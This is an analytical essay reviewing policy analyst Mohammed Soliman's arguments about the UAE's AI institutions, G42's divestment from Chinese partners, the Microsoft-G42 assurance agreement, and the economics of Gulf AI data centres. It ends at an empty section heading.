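# Mohammed Soliman on the UAE's AI Strategy and G42

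## Who Soliman is and how he reads the UAE's AI institutions

Mohammed Soliman, a policy analyst in Washington, argues that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can become a global hub for artificial intelligence that runs on American technology, and that the United States gains by helping it. He says the UAE supplies energy, capital and political will, while American firms supply chips, cloud services and much of the expertise. In his view, this partnership would spread American technology in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia before Chinese technology takes hold there.

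The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf. Abu Dhabi, the capital, has most of the oil and most of the AI institutions that Soliman writes about. His work from 2023 and 2024 often covers the UAE alone. His later reports tend to group it with the other members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, so a claim he makes about "the Gulf" may only partly apply to the UAE.

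### Career and funders

Soliman trained as an engineer at the Egyptian Aviation Academy and began his career in Cairo as an engineer and consultant. He later earned a master's degree at Georgetown University. The Middle East Institute's *Mohammed Soliman* page lists his two main positions as senior fellow at the institute, a Washington think tank founded in 1946, and director at McLarty Associates, an advisory firm where he works on technology, AI, finance and energy. His advisory work therefore largely overlaps with his research. He is also a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute and Third Way, and his book *West Asia*, on American strategy in the region, came out in early 2026.

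The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American venture capital firm, supported Soliman's two long reports on AI in the Gulf. In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) argues for linking the six states' AI infrastructure. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) is a primer on the same subject for general readers. In both reports, he acknowledges the support and states that the opinions are his alone.

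The Middle East Institute also takes money from the Emirati state, and it publishes the amounts. The UAE embassy was its largest donor in 2024, giving $1,775,000, according to the institute's *2024 Contributors* (2025). G42, the Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company, gave $25,000 that year. The embassy was again the largest donor in the first nine months of 2025, giving $1,312,500 compared with $1,000,000 from Qatar's embassy, according to the institute's *2025 Contributors* (2025). The institute's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditor's Report* (2026) lists total grants and contributions of $5.74 million for 2024 and $7.49 million for 2025. If the two sets of documents count gifts in the same way, the embassy provided about 31 per cent of the 2024 total.

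In December 2025 Soliman visited the UAE with seven other Washington researchers on a trip about AI that the embassy sponsored. The others came from a range of institutions, including the American Enterprise Institute, the Stimson Center and the Council on Foreign Relations. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council says it hosted a lunch for the group on 10 December, the day Soliman's report *From Crude to Compute* came out.

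The Middle East Institute says it keeps sole editorial control of its work, and none of these payments shows that a donor influenced what Soliman wrote. But his employer's largest contributor has a direct stake in the policy he recommends. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), which assessed the UAE for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, has similar funding ties. Google paid for the study, and the UAE embassy supports other work at the authors' centre.

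### The institutions

In the primer, Soliman presents the UAE's AI institutions as steps in a single policy: a ministry in 2017, G42 in 2018, a university in 2019 and an investment company in 2024.

Soliman refers to a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, but the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* describes a ministerial post. Al Olama became minister of state for artificial intelligence in 2017, the first minister in the world with that role, and in July 2020 he also took on the digital economy and remote work. He chairs the council that brings AI projects into federal departments. At an Atlantic Council event in April 2024, he argued that AI would become a foundation of most governments, so they needed officials who could study its effects and "steer it". He still held the job in July 2026, when he represented the UAE's president at a United Nations meeting in Geneva,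 according to Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

Soliman treats the post as a sign of the state's commitment but says little about Al Olama, who holds it. In the primer, Al Olama appears in a photo caption and in the title of a magazine profile that Soliman cites as a source on the ministry.

The national strategy also dates from 2017. It sets eight objectives for 2031 and projects that AI will add 335 billion dirhams ($91.2 billion) to the economy. Soliman and Vincent Carchidi, then a non-resident scholar at the Middle East Institute, read it as a statement of long-term intent in *The technical is geopolitical* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2023). They highlighted its goals of building a "fertile ecosystem" for AI, making the country a test bed, and matching research to industry. They also connected the strategy to the UAE's defence industry,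 where the American contractor L3Harris was helping to set up a machine-learning hub and EDGE, the state-owned arms group, had just bought a majority stake in the Estonian robotics firm Milrem.

A minister and a strategy are good evidence that a government cares about AI, but not that it governs AI well. Ray and colleagues are more useful than Soliman on governance. They count more than fifty chief AI officers in Emirati public bodies and find that the officers' authority varies. The country's 2024 charter on AI lists twelve ethical priorities, from safety to human oversight, but has no means of enforcement. They give the UAE an overall score of 17.3 out of 25, which rates as "advanced", and a middling mark for governance. Soliman also cites rankings, including a government-readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which placed the UAE 13th in 2024 and 19th in 2025, after a change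 of method.

Soliman calls G42 the UAE's "sovereign AI champion". Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs the company, which sells AI and cloud computing to sectors from healthcare to government. Soliman cites it, along with Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and Qatar's Qai, as proof that Gulf states want to produce AI as well as buy it. G42's past ties to China and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in it have made it the Emirati AI institution most disputed in Washington.

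The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is meant to train computer scientists in the UAE. Soliman sees it as part of a push for a "self-sufficient, knowledge-based economy", but the country still seems far from self-sufficient. Ray and colleagues note that expatriates make up 89 per cent of the population, and a Stanford index ranks the UAE 26th of 32 for its concentration of AI talent. They describe the talent pool as small, highly skilled and growing, and they credit new visas as well as training. Soliman also favours recruiting from abroad, and in *From Crude to Compute* he wants the Gulf states to draw on engineers from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq.

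MGX supplies the money. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, set it up with G42 in 2024, and Soliman describes it as a $100 billion firm for investing in AI infrastructure. He cites Mubadala's launch announcement but does not explain whether the $100 billion is capital in hand, a target, or the value of projects MGX might help finance, so it is safer to read the figure as a measure of ambition than of spending. Soliman (2024), in *The UAE and US elevate tech to a cornerstone of their relationship*, noted that MGX had joined a multibillion-dollar funding round for OpenAI and formed a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners to pay for data centres and the power to run them. Kuwait's sovereign fund joined that partnership in June 2025, which Soliman took as a sign that the UAE's investment in AI was attracting its neighbours.

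### Falcon and the other Emirati models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon language models. It launched the first large one in March 2023, with 40 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Carchidi and Soliman thought Falcon mattered because TII had used less than a quarter as many parameters, and less computing power, without giving up quality.

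They offered no test scores to support the last part. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Falcon. The argument still made sense as strategy, since a small state that could not outspend the American laboratories might do well by being economical.

By October 2024 Soliman was making a different point, that the UAE's language models made it a technology leader "rather than only an investor", especially because they served languages the industry had tended to neglect. Falcon 2 handled English, French, Spanish, German and others, Jais worked in Arabic and English, and NANDA was a Hindi model. These models did show that people in the UAE could build such systems, but the essay gives no figures on how well they performed or how many people used them, which he would have needed to support the claim of leadership.

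TII released two more models in May 2025, and Soliman misstates how they are related. In the primer he calls Falcon-H1 the "higher-performing version" of Falcon Arabic. But the title of TII's announcement, which he quotes in an endnote, lists them as separate models: Falcon Arabic, the first Arabic model in the series, and Falcon-H1, a high-performance model. The error is minor, but it is in the only sentence about models in his profile of the UAE.

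In September 2025 the UAE also released K2 Think, an open-source reasoning model that was cheap to run and won praise from industry researchers, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). But in late 2026 the strongest models come from American laboratories, and the best openly released ones are Chinese. Falcon, Jais and K2 Think are still good evidence that the UAE can train its own models, but they no longer do much to support the claim that it leads.

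### What he has said on safety

Soliman discussed AI safety first and most fully in May 2023, with Carchidi. They described systems like ChatGPT as remarkable but immature, and proposed that the United States and the UAE work together on their weaknesses.

They began with hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible text that is false or nonsensical. The UAE was already considering such models for government work, and an American defence agency was monitoring the technology closely, so both governments had a practical reason to fund joint research.

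Their second proposal was a US-UAE working group on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. Its members would include scientists, philosophers and engineers. They pointed to computer scientists who doubted the existing tests, among them Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the use of human exams to grade language models. Carchidi and Soliman reasoned that because all such models share the same basic limitations, a good set of tests would work for any company or country, and other Middle Eastern states could adopt it later. The working group would also let the two governments agree on how to measure basic competence without promising to share advanced military systems.

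They also wanted the UAE to commit to responsible military AI, by which they meant accepting limits on certain kinds of military research and development. The UAE had not signed the "Call to Action" at a summit on the subject in the Netherlands that February. They argued that signing up to such principles would give a small country some leverage over a much larger partner, where a handful of companies often set the AI agenda.

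These proposals concern reliability, measurement and the conduct of armed forces. They do not address the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems, and the authors were impatient with what they called the "quasi-messianic visions" of some American developers. Within that scope, the ideas were specific enough for officials to act on, especially the benchmark group.

Little of this appears in the later work. The Middle East Institute lists a late 2023 article by Soliman that welcomed Britain's AI Safety Summit as a diplomatic milestone. In *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, Carchidi and Soliman (2024) called for American leadership in global AI governance as the last of five recommendations for staying ahead of China. The executive summary of *From Crude to Compute* covers chips, electricity grids, investment rules and talent, but not model safety.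 The primer covers the risks of AI in three sentences near the front, ending with the remark that there are more questions than answers. Soliman does sit on the expert advisory group of an international commission on responsible military AI, so he has kept an interest in at least one part of the subject.

### From models to compute

In 2023 Soliman was interested in the UAE as a place where people built AI models and might think about them more soberly than Silicon Valley did. His October 2024 essay, prompted by the Emirati president Mohamed bin Zayed's visit to the White House, spends only two sentences on the Emirati models. Most of it is about the UAE's relationship with Washington, which was moving from oil to technology. Soliman paid close attention to whom the president met: the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and BlackRock, and nobody from an oil company.

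A month later Carchidi and Soliman placed the UAE in a theory of great-power competition. They defined "AI supremacy" as a state's relative ability to manage everything from basic research, through commercial products and military uses, to the international politics of AI. They treated the UAE largely as a country that the United States was trying to draw out of China's technological orbit.

Soliman's main subject since 2025 has been compute, which he defines as the ability to run advanced software and AI at scale. This takes advanced chips, very large data centres and a great deal of electricity working together. Compute is one part of what he calls the AI stack, meaning everything AI depends on. He borrowed "stack" from India's public system for digital identity and payments. A diagram in the primer shows seven layers: regulation, talent, industrial capabilities, energy and cooling, hardware,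 models and data. Models, which drew his interest in 2023, are now one of these layers. He expects the UAE to earn its place mostly through energy and data centres, although he and Carchidi first admired Falcon for needing so little computing power.

Soliman also describes compute in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Early in the primer he calls it "hierarchical and scarce", which only a few countries and firms can assemble, and he rests its political value on that scarcity. Towards the end he calls it "increasingly redundant, scalable, and replicable" when arguing that the United States would not have to defend Gulf data centres as it once defended oil facilities. Both can be true up to a point, since a company with spare capacity in several countries can move its work even when chips are scarce worldwide. But the UAE gets less leverage from a data centre in Abu Dhabi if that data centre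 is easy to replace.

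## G42's break with China and the Microsoft deal as a model

G42 worked closely with Chinese companies in its early years. A month after Microsoft invested in G42, Soliman (2024) listed the main ties in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*. G42 had partnerships with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under American sanctions, and BGI Genomics, a gene-sequencing firm. It had also invested in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and ran a $10 billion investment fund with an office in Shanghai.

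Soliman's explanation was commercial. The UAE wanted to lead in technology before the oil era ended, and Chinese firms sold advanced equipment cheaply and were more willing than others to share intellectual property and set up joint ventures. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China and the Middle East* (2024), he told the panel, which advises Congress, that Gulf governments chose Huawei in the mid-2010s because it cost 40 to 50 per cent less than its rivals and could build networks quickly, before the Expo in Dubai and the World Cup in Doha. He guessed that Chinese companies had built almost half of the Gulf's IT networks.

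Low prices explain why G42 bought from Huawei, but not all of American officials' concerns. In *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a study for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Dent and Rumley (2024) note that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, used to run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm, and signed a deal with Huawei there. DarkMatter took part in years of hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists, according to a Wired investigation cited in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. Soliman's essay does not mention DarkMatter.

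A more serious allegation came out in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye says the newspaper relied on two sources for the link to Huawei, and it is unclear whether G42 broke any law or knew how China would use the technology. Soliman had told the commission that technology flowed "very much from China to the region, not the other way around", but the Financial Times report, if correct, describes at least one important exception.

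### Pressure and divestment

G42 was a priority for the White House in its dealings with the UAE throughout 2023. That year the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess whether the United States could trust the company with advanced technology. Gannon looked into its leaders, suppliers and security, and gradually became the person who told Emirati officials what Washington wanted them to change, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarised in July 2026. The pressure became public in November 2023, when the New York Times reported that American officials were pushing G42 to drop Huawei (Fortune, 2023).

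G42 gave way in stages. A representative later told the CSIS researchers that the company sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms, xFusion and Honor, that month. In December Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." This did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China. In January 2024 he wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, suggesting that G42 might belong on the Entity List, which names the foreign companies and people subject to the strictest American export controls. The following month G42's investment fund announced that it had sold all its holdings in China.

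G42 says it scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

Microsoft announced its investment in April 2024. Raimondo, whose department helped broker the deal, said it was partly meant to bring the UAE out of China's "camp", according to The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024).

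Soliman's essay presents all this as Abu Dhabi's decision to align with the United States. That is true, but the UAE decided under heavy pressure and secured good terms in return. Soliman (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, came closer to this view, writing that the UAE was "not merely bowing to US demands" and was using its assets to negotiate better terms. On that reading, G42 has a strong reason to comply as long as American technology is worth the concessions.

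### What the assurance agreement does

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement has a misleading name, because Microsoft describes it as an agreement between itself and G42. The companies developed it "in close consultation" with the American and Emirati governments and gave assurances to both, but Microsoft's announcement does not list either government as a party.

The companies made two broad promises: to strengthen security and compliance in the infrastructure they run together in different countries, and to obey American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Microsoft already has to follow American law, so the second promise matters mostly because it binds G42, an Emirati company, by contract.

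Under the reported terms, G42 cannot use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This may be the strongest safeguard, because G42 would then have a lot to lose if Microsoft cut it off.

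Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. Soliman thought this would give Smith a better view of the company's operations and plans, and he told the commission that Microsoft could now take part in discussions about G42's commercial deals. But Microsoft holds a minority stake, and its announcement mentions no veto. Microsoft is supposed to keep watch on G42, yet it also has its own interests to protect as G42's shareholder, supplier and customer. When the CSIS researchers visited in late 2024, G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, were building three data centres for Microsoft in the UAE.

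Microsoft did not publish the agreement with its announcement. It did not explain how anyone would detect a breach, who would decide that one had happened, or what the penalty would be. Other governments would need those details to copy the agreement.

### The "blueprint" argument

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Soliman (2024) argues that Gulf governments see advanced technology as essential to their development, so if the United States refuses them AI chips because of their ties to China, they may conclude that it is trying to sabotage their future. They "will not hesitate to purchase exactly what they require," he writes, whether from China or the United States. By this logic, refusing them chips strengthens the ties to China that Washington objects to.

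In his May essay, Soliman argued that the Microsoft deal showed the United States could sell the technology on conditions, with the partner getting what it needed in return for giving up Chinese hardware. He called the deal a "blueprint" for engaging with other partners, and in April 2025 he suggested extending it to Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Some American officials viewed the deal similarly. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

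In the essay, Soliman says he made the blueprint argument to the commission. His written statement does not mention the deal, but the transcript largely supports his account. When Commissioner Jonathan Stivers asked whether the deal was a success story, Soliman called it "a model in terms of governance" that the United States could follow with other countries.

Soliman was more cautious at the hearing than in the essay. The companies had announced the deal a few days earlier, and Stivers asked whether the United States could trust G42 to cut off its Chinese suppliers. Soliman said he assumed that Washington had demanded guardrails, but that he had no information about them. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, asked whether any agreement stopped Chinese military entities from using computing infrastructure in countries like the UAE to develop AI. Soliman did not believe there was one. So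 he was recommending the deal as a model before he knew its main terms, and the essay a month later added little to what the companies had announced.

Soliman sensibly limited his claim, writing that it was "premature" to call such partnerships an "AI alliance" because the UAE and other countries would keep pursuing their own interests. The details of enforcement therefore matter more, since the conditions have to hold even when those interests change.

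Soliman's proposal for a permanent US-Gulf dialogue on licensing and compliance gets less attention than the blueprint but would probably be easier to copy. He told the commission that the G42 deal had relied on "a few names here, a few names there" meeting to solve problems, and he wanted a regular forum instead. The deal also depended on an unusual arrangement in Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon could speak for both the company and the national security establishment. It would be harder to repeat in Saudi Arabia, because the kingdom was expanding joint ventures with the Chinese firms Alibaba and SenseTime at the time of the CSIS study.

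### The critics' case

In July 2024 the House committees on China and foreign affairs demanded an intelligence review of the ties between G42, its affiliates and China. The Republicans' letter also raised G42's past surveillance work, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI*. Days later a delegation from the China committee travelled to the UAE, but its meetings there were cancelled at the last moment at the Emirati ambassador's request. Politico then reported that Microsoft planned to scale back the sensitive technology it would share with G42. Dent and Rumley thought the Emirati president's visit to Washington that September had eased the government's wider concerns, but Congress had shown over the summer that it had little trust in the arrangement.

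Congress had good reason to doubt the divestment. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The CSIS researchers concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a divestment. They also found it odd that China had not publicly complained about the scrapped hardware, and wondered whether it had a quiet understanding with the UAE. That is speculation, but the transfer to Lunate seriously weakens the sale as evidence of a break with China.

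G42's promises also don't cover other Emirati companies. The state-owned telecommunications company e& works with both Microsoft and Huawei. In February 2024 it signed a memorandum with Huawei on making its networks and data centres more energy-efficient. As of 2021, e& also owned 40 per cent of Khazna. One senior Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

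Sheikh Tahnoon's many roles create a conflict of interest that Soliman does not discuss. He is the national security adviser of a government that vouches for G42, and he chairs G42, heads MGX and oversees Lunate. Soliman's account of Sheikh Tahnoon's March 2025 trip to Washington shows how these roles overlap. Sheikh Tahnoon met the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss Emirati access to American chips. Soon afterwards, a US government panel that reviews foreign investment cleared G42's stake in Cerebras, an American chipmaker that relied on G42 for most of its income. This overlap gives little reason to trust assurances about G42's conduct, though it does not show that anyone acted improperly.

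Leaks could happen even if G42 keeps its word. A Chinese company could use American chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet. Hackers could steal a model's parameters, or weights, and run a copy. The CSIS researchers toured one of G42's data centres and found that its security seemed to match normal American commercial standards. But those standards mainly protect against ordinary cybercrime, and a Chinese intelligence agency would be much harder to stop. The researchers acknowledged that data centres in the United States have the same weakness.

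Most of these critics did not want to cut the UAE off. The CSIS researchers, some of whom had travelled at the UAE's expense, supported Microsoft's projects but advised caution about the country's larger plans. Dent and Rumley wanted Washington to refuse chip licences unless buyers met strict safeguards, and suggested asking them to screen Chinese investment in sensitive industries. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, went furthest, urging the government to consider suspending further transfers even though it treated the missile report as unconfirmed. The other critics differed from Soliman mainly over how much to ask for in return for the chips.

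### What G42's safeguards can show

G42 had already accepted costly restrictions when it began to receive Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. It built new data centres with Western hardware, barred Chinese nationals from them and hired American government contractors to test their defences. It also adopted more than 100 security controls from an American government standard and agreed to check its customers, especially those training advanced models. One executive complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers away, which, if true, is some evidence that G42 took the rules seriously.

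G42 has since begun testing a system called the Common Operating Picture, meant to let American officials see how the company uses American AI chips in the UAE. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster, down to each token, the small unit of text or data that a model processes, and continuously checks that only authorised customers are using the chips. Helberg, who had asked Soliman in 2024 about Chinese military access, praised the system after becoming a senior State Department official: "It's a voluntary framework. It's incredibly positive."

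If the system works as described, it answers much of Helberg's original question, because it could reveal an unapproved user or a customer running unexpected work. But a log can show that an approved customer used a chip without identifying who controls that customer. The system can't track a trained model after someone copies it elsewhere or stop an engineer from passing on what they know. It also doesn't cover e& or reveal what G42 shared with Huawei before the break. The public description comes from the Emirati government, which has an interest in making the system sound good, so an independent test would be much more convincing.

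Even so, American officials have become more confident. The Wall Street Journal reported that Gannon's work helped ease suspicion of G42, and in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more trusted category for exports. Officials can see intelligence that the public can't, so their judgement deserves some weight. CSIS, Dent and Rumley, and FDD all warned about leaks, but none documented a case of American AI chips reaching China through G42.

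### Whether China was a real alternative

Soliman's argument depends on the UAE being able to turn to China. It could certainly do so for telecommunications, where Huawei was already well established, but his own later work undercuts his argument for large AI data centres. In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman says that China "still cannot produce or deploy advanced chips at gigawatt scale". A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and the UAE now wants to build at that scale. He calls the United States the only country able to support AI infrastructure of that size in the Gulf.

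If China could not do this in December 2025, it was even less able to in April 2024, when Soliman warned that refusal would send Gulf states to Beijing. The UAE could still have bought smaller systems from China. Soliman points to Malaysia, which has deployed Huawei's AI servers along with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American refusal would also have caused resentment, and a Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was already using slow American licensing to win back Emirati officials. But the UAE's build-out would have been much smaller or later. The United States therefore had more bargaining power than Soliman suggested, and could probably have asked for published terms or for commitments that covered Lunate and e&.

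In December 2025 he made a stronger version of the argument, saying that China may catch up within a few years, so the United States has a "critical window" in which to lock the Gulf into its technology. That only works if the Gulf states stay locked in. A senior Microsoft executive told the CSIS researchers that high switching costs would keep the UAE on American systems, but the researchers were sceptical, because a company as rich as G42 can hire engineers to move its work. G42 was already designing its services to run on several kinds of chips. Emirati officials also told the researchers that they were willing to break with China on AI mainly because they thought American technology was better. The researchers warned that if the United States lost its lead, the UAE could turn back to Chinese suppliers, as it had for 5G.

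## Whether the UAE can become an AI hub on American technology

The UAE cannot build large AI data centres without American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which limited worldwide exports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

The rule would have let a lot of hardware into the Gulf, though Soliman describes it as strict. According to *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a foreign company that met American security standards could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2027. Trusted American companies could also have placed up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one Gulf country.

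President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May and agreed to a joint campus of AI data centres there, with 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes preliminary terms of 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. According to The Cipher Brief, the administration said the campus would help those companies serve customers in Africa, Europe and Asia. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* reports that, in return, the UAE promised to match its data centres at home with equal ones in the United States.

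The chips came slowly. The Commerce Department approved the first exports in October 2025, once the UAE had confirmed its matching investment. In November it allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a Middle East Institute memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Soliman welcomed this as a precedent but noted that a gigawatt of capacity needs about 500,000 chips. On that figure, the licence covered about 7 per cent of the chips needed for a project the size of Stargate UAE. He asked the department to publish the security conditions it had attached and, because AI chips become outdated quickly, to set a timetable for deliveries.

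### Soliman's argument

Soliman starts from electricity, which he calls the "true constraint" on AI. In the primer, he says data centres use 4.4 per cent of American electricity and will use 12 per cent by 2028. The 12 per cent is the top of the range in the Department of Energy study behind those figures, which projected 6.7 to 12 per cent. He expects the world to try to add 200 to 300 gigawatts of AI capacity within five years and thinks few places can power it.

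Soliman argues that the Gulf can become an AI hub on American technology. The six GCC states hold 21.4 per cent of the world's natural gas reserves and 32.6 per cent of its crude oil, he writes in *From Crude to Compute*, and they are adding solar and nuclear power. Their sovereign wealth funds can commit large sums without a long budget process. They also sit between Europe, Africa and South Asia, where undersea cables already meet. The Gulf could therefore use American chips to run AI for countries that can't build enough compute themselves, and become the third major centre of compute after the United States and China.

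Soliman calls energy, data centres and semiconductors the "Compute Triangle" in his book *West Asia*, according to *Reverse Engineering the New Middle East*, a 2026 review in American Affairs. The UAE has the energy and is building the data centres, but it needs Washington's permission for the semiconductors.

Soliman wants a bargain he calls "compute-for-alignment", in which Gulf states would get American technology in return for adopting American standards and safeguards. The United States would take on no new duty to defend them. Under the old arrangement, which he calls "oil-for-security", Gulf states supplied oil and the United States protected them.

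The book, published in the same month as the primer, suggests the opposite. In it Soliman says that the United States "once underwrote oil infrastructure through the Carter Doctrine" and should now adopt an "AI-First Doctrine". In the Carter Doctrine of 1980, President Jimmy Carter threatened to use military force to protect American interests in the Gulf. If Washington underwrites data centres in the same way, it will be hard to avoid defending them.

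Soliman wants the United States to name the GCC states "trusted AI allies" and license chips for them faster. He also wants a fast track for Gulf investors through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which cleared G42's stake in Cerebras. The investors would have to meet conditions on who uses the technology, who works on site and where the equipment is. He proposes a formal US-GCC compact to guarantee the exchange of chips for energy and capital, but doesn't set out its terms. The Gulf states would connect their electricity grids and data centres, align their data laws and create a joint AI investment fund.

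The UAE would gain less from this regional plan than its neighbours. It already has its own agreement with Washington, and Soliman acknowledges that the United States judges each country separately in its investment reviews. He sensibly suggests that each state build first and connect later, so the UAE would not have to wait for the other five to agree.

### Checking the numbers

Soliman forecasts that the GCC could account for 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chip deployments over the next decade. He shows no calculation, and his other figures suggest a lower share. In the primer, he says that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, which is about 3 to 5 per cent of the 200 to 300 gigawatts he expects worldwide. A 10 per cent share would take 20 to 30 gigawatts. The comparison is rough because the forecast covers a longer period and counts chips rather than gigawatts.

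Those plans also look likely to run late. The primer cites an estimate that data-centre capacity across the GCC will triple to 3.3 gigawatts by 2030, which implies about 1.1 gigawatts now. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN plans 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Adding that and Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt to existing capacity gives 4 gigawatts, so either the estimate is too low or some of these projects will be delayed. Most of the 8 to 10 gigawatts could still arrive after 2030, but the primer gives no date for it.

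Abu Dhabi could probably find the money. Soliman (2026) writes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that a gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion. At that rate, the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost $150 billion to $250 billion. That is well above MGX's $100 billion, although War on the Rocks reports that MGX may raise up to $50 billion from outside investors. American companies could pay for some of the campus, but Soliman says Gulf states often put up the capital to attract them. The promise to build equal data centres in the United States could double the cost.

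Sheikh Tahnoon controls funds worth $1.5 trillion, so even the doubled bill may be affordable. But AI chips last only three to five years, and the UAE would have to keep replacing them. Spending announced so far is also far smaller than that bill. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* puts it at just over $30 billion across the GCC by 2030, enough for about one gigawatt at Soliman's lower price.

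The campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at full load. That is nearly 6 per cent of what the GCC generated in 2023, and roughly the output of Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant. The UAE would need to build new power stations as well as use its spare capacity. It couldn't import much power from its neighbours, because the link between the GCC's grids carries at most 1.2 gigawatts, about a quarter of what the campus needs. Soliman wants to expand the link, which is now used mainly in emergencies, but doesn't say by how much.

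Cheap electricity matters less than he suggests. Industrial customers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh pay 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, with help from subsidies, according to Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale*. The American average was about 8 cents in 2024. A data centre using a gigawatt all year would save about $175 million if its power were 2 cents cheaper, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of building it. Getting power quickly is worth much more, because expensive chips produce no revenue until they are connected. The Gulf is strong here, and Transformer, an AI news site, points to its experience of building power plants, its supply chains and its lighter permitting.

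Cooling data centres is another cost in a hot, dry region. Soliman notes that Saudi data centres alone used 15 billion litres of water in a year, and the remedies he lists, such as recycling and desalination, are expensive.

### Who needs a data centre nearby

Soliman's figures on latency, the delay between a request and a response, are sound. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between the Gulf and Mumbai, 2,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 20 milliseconds. A round trip between Virginia and Mumbai, 13,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 130. Soliman gives 25 to 40 milliseconds for the first route and 150 to 200 for the second, which are reasonable because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay.

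People would notice the difference in a spoken conversation with an AI, in live translation or when controlling a robot remotely, but not when a chatbot takes ten seconds to write an answer or an AI agent works on a task for hours. A model doesn't need to be trained near its users. In Al Bawaba's *Middle East Emerging as a Key AI Data Center Nexus* (2025), the Boston Consulting Group promoted the region for "non-latency-sensitive" inference, which is almost the reverse of Soliman's argument. BCG's may be the better sales pitch, because it depends more on power and cost than on distance.

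Soliman also compares the Gulf with the wrong competitor. A company that needs a fast connection to users in Mumbai can build in India, where Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in October 2025. He says Frankfurt is too far to serve the eastern Mediterranean well, but Athens is about 1,800 kilometres from Frankfurt and 3,300 from Abu Dhabi. His argument is stronger for East Africa, which is much closer to the Gulf than to Europe.

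The Gulf needs more cables too. The largest system planned within the GCC, a $500 million project by Qatar's Ooredoo, should be ready in late 2027, according to Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race* (2026).

### Whether energy is the true constraint

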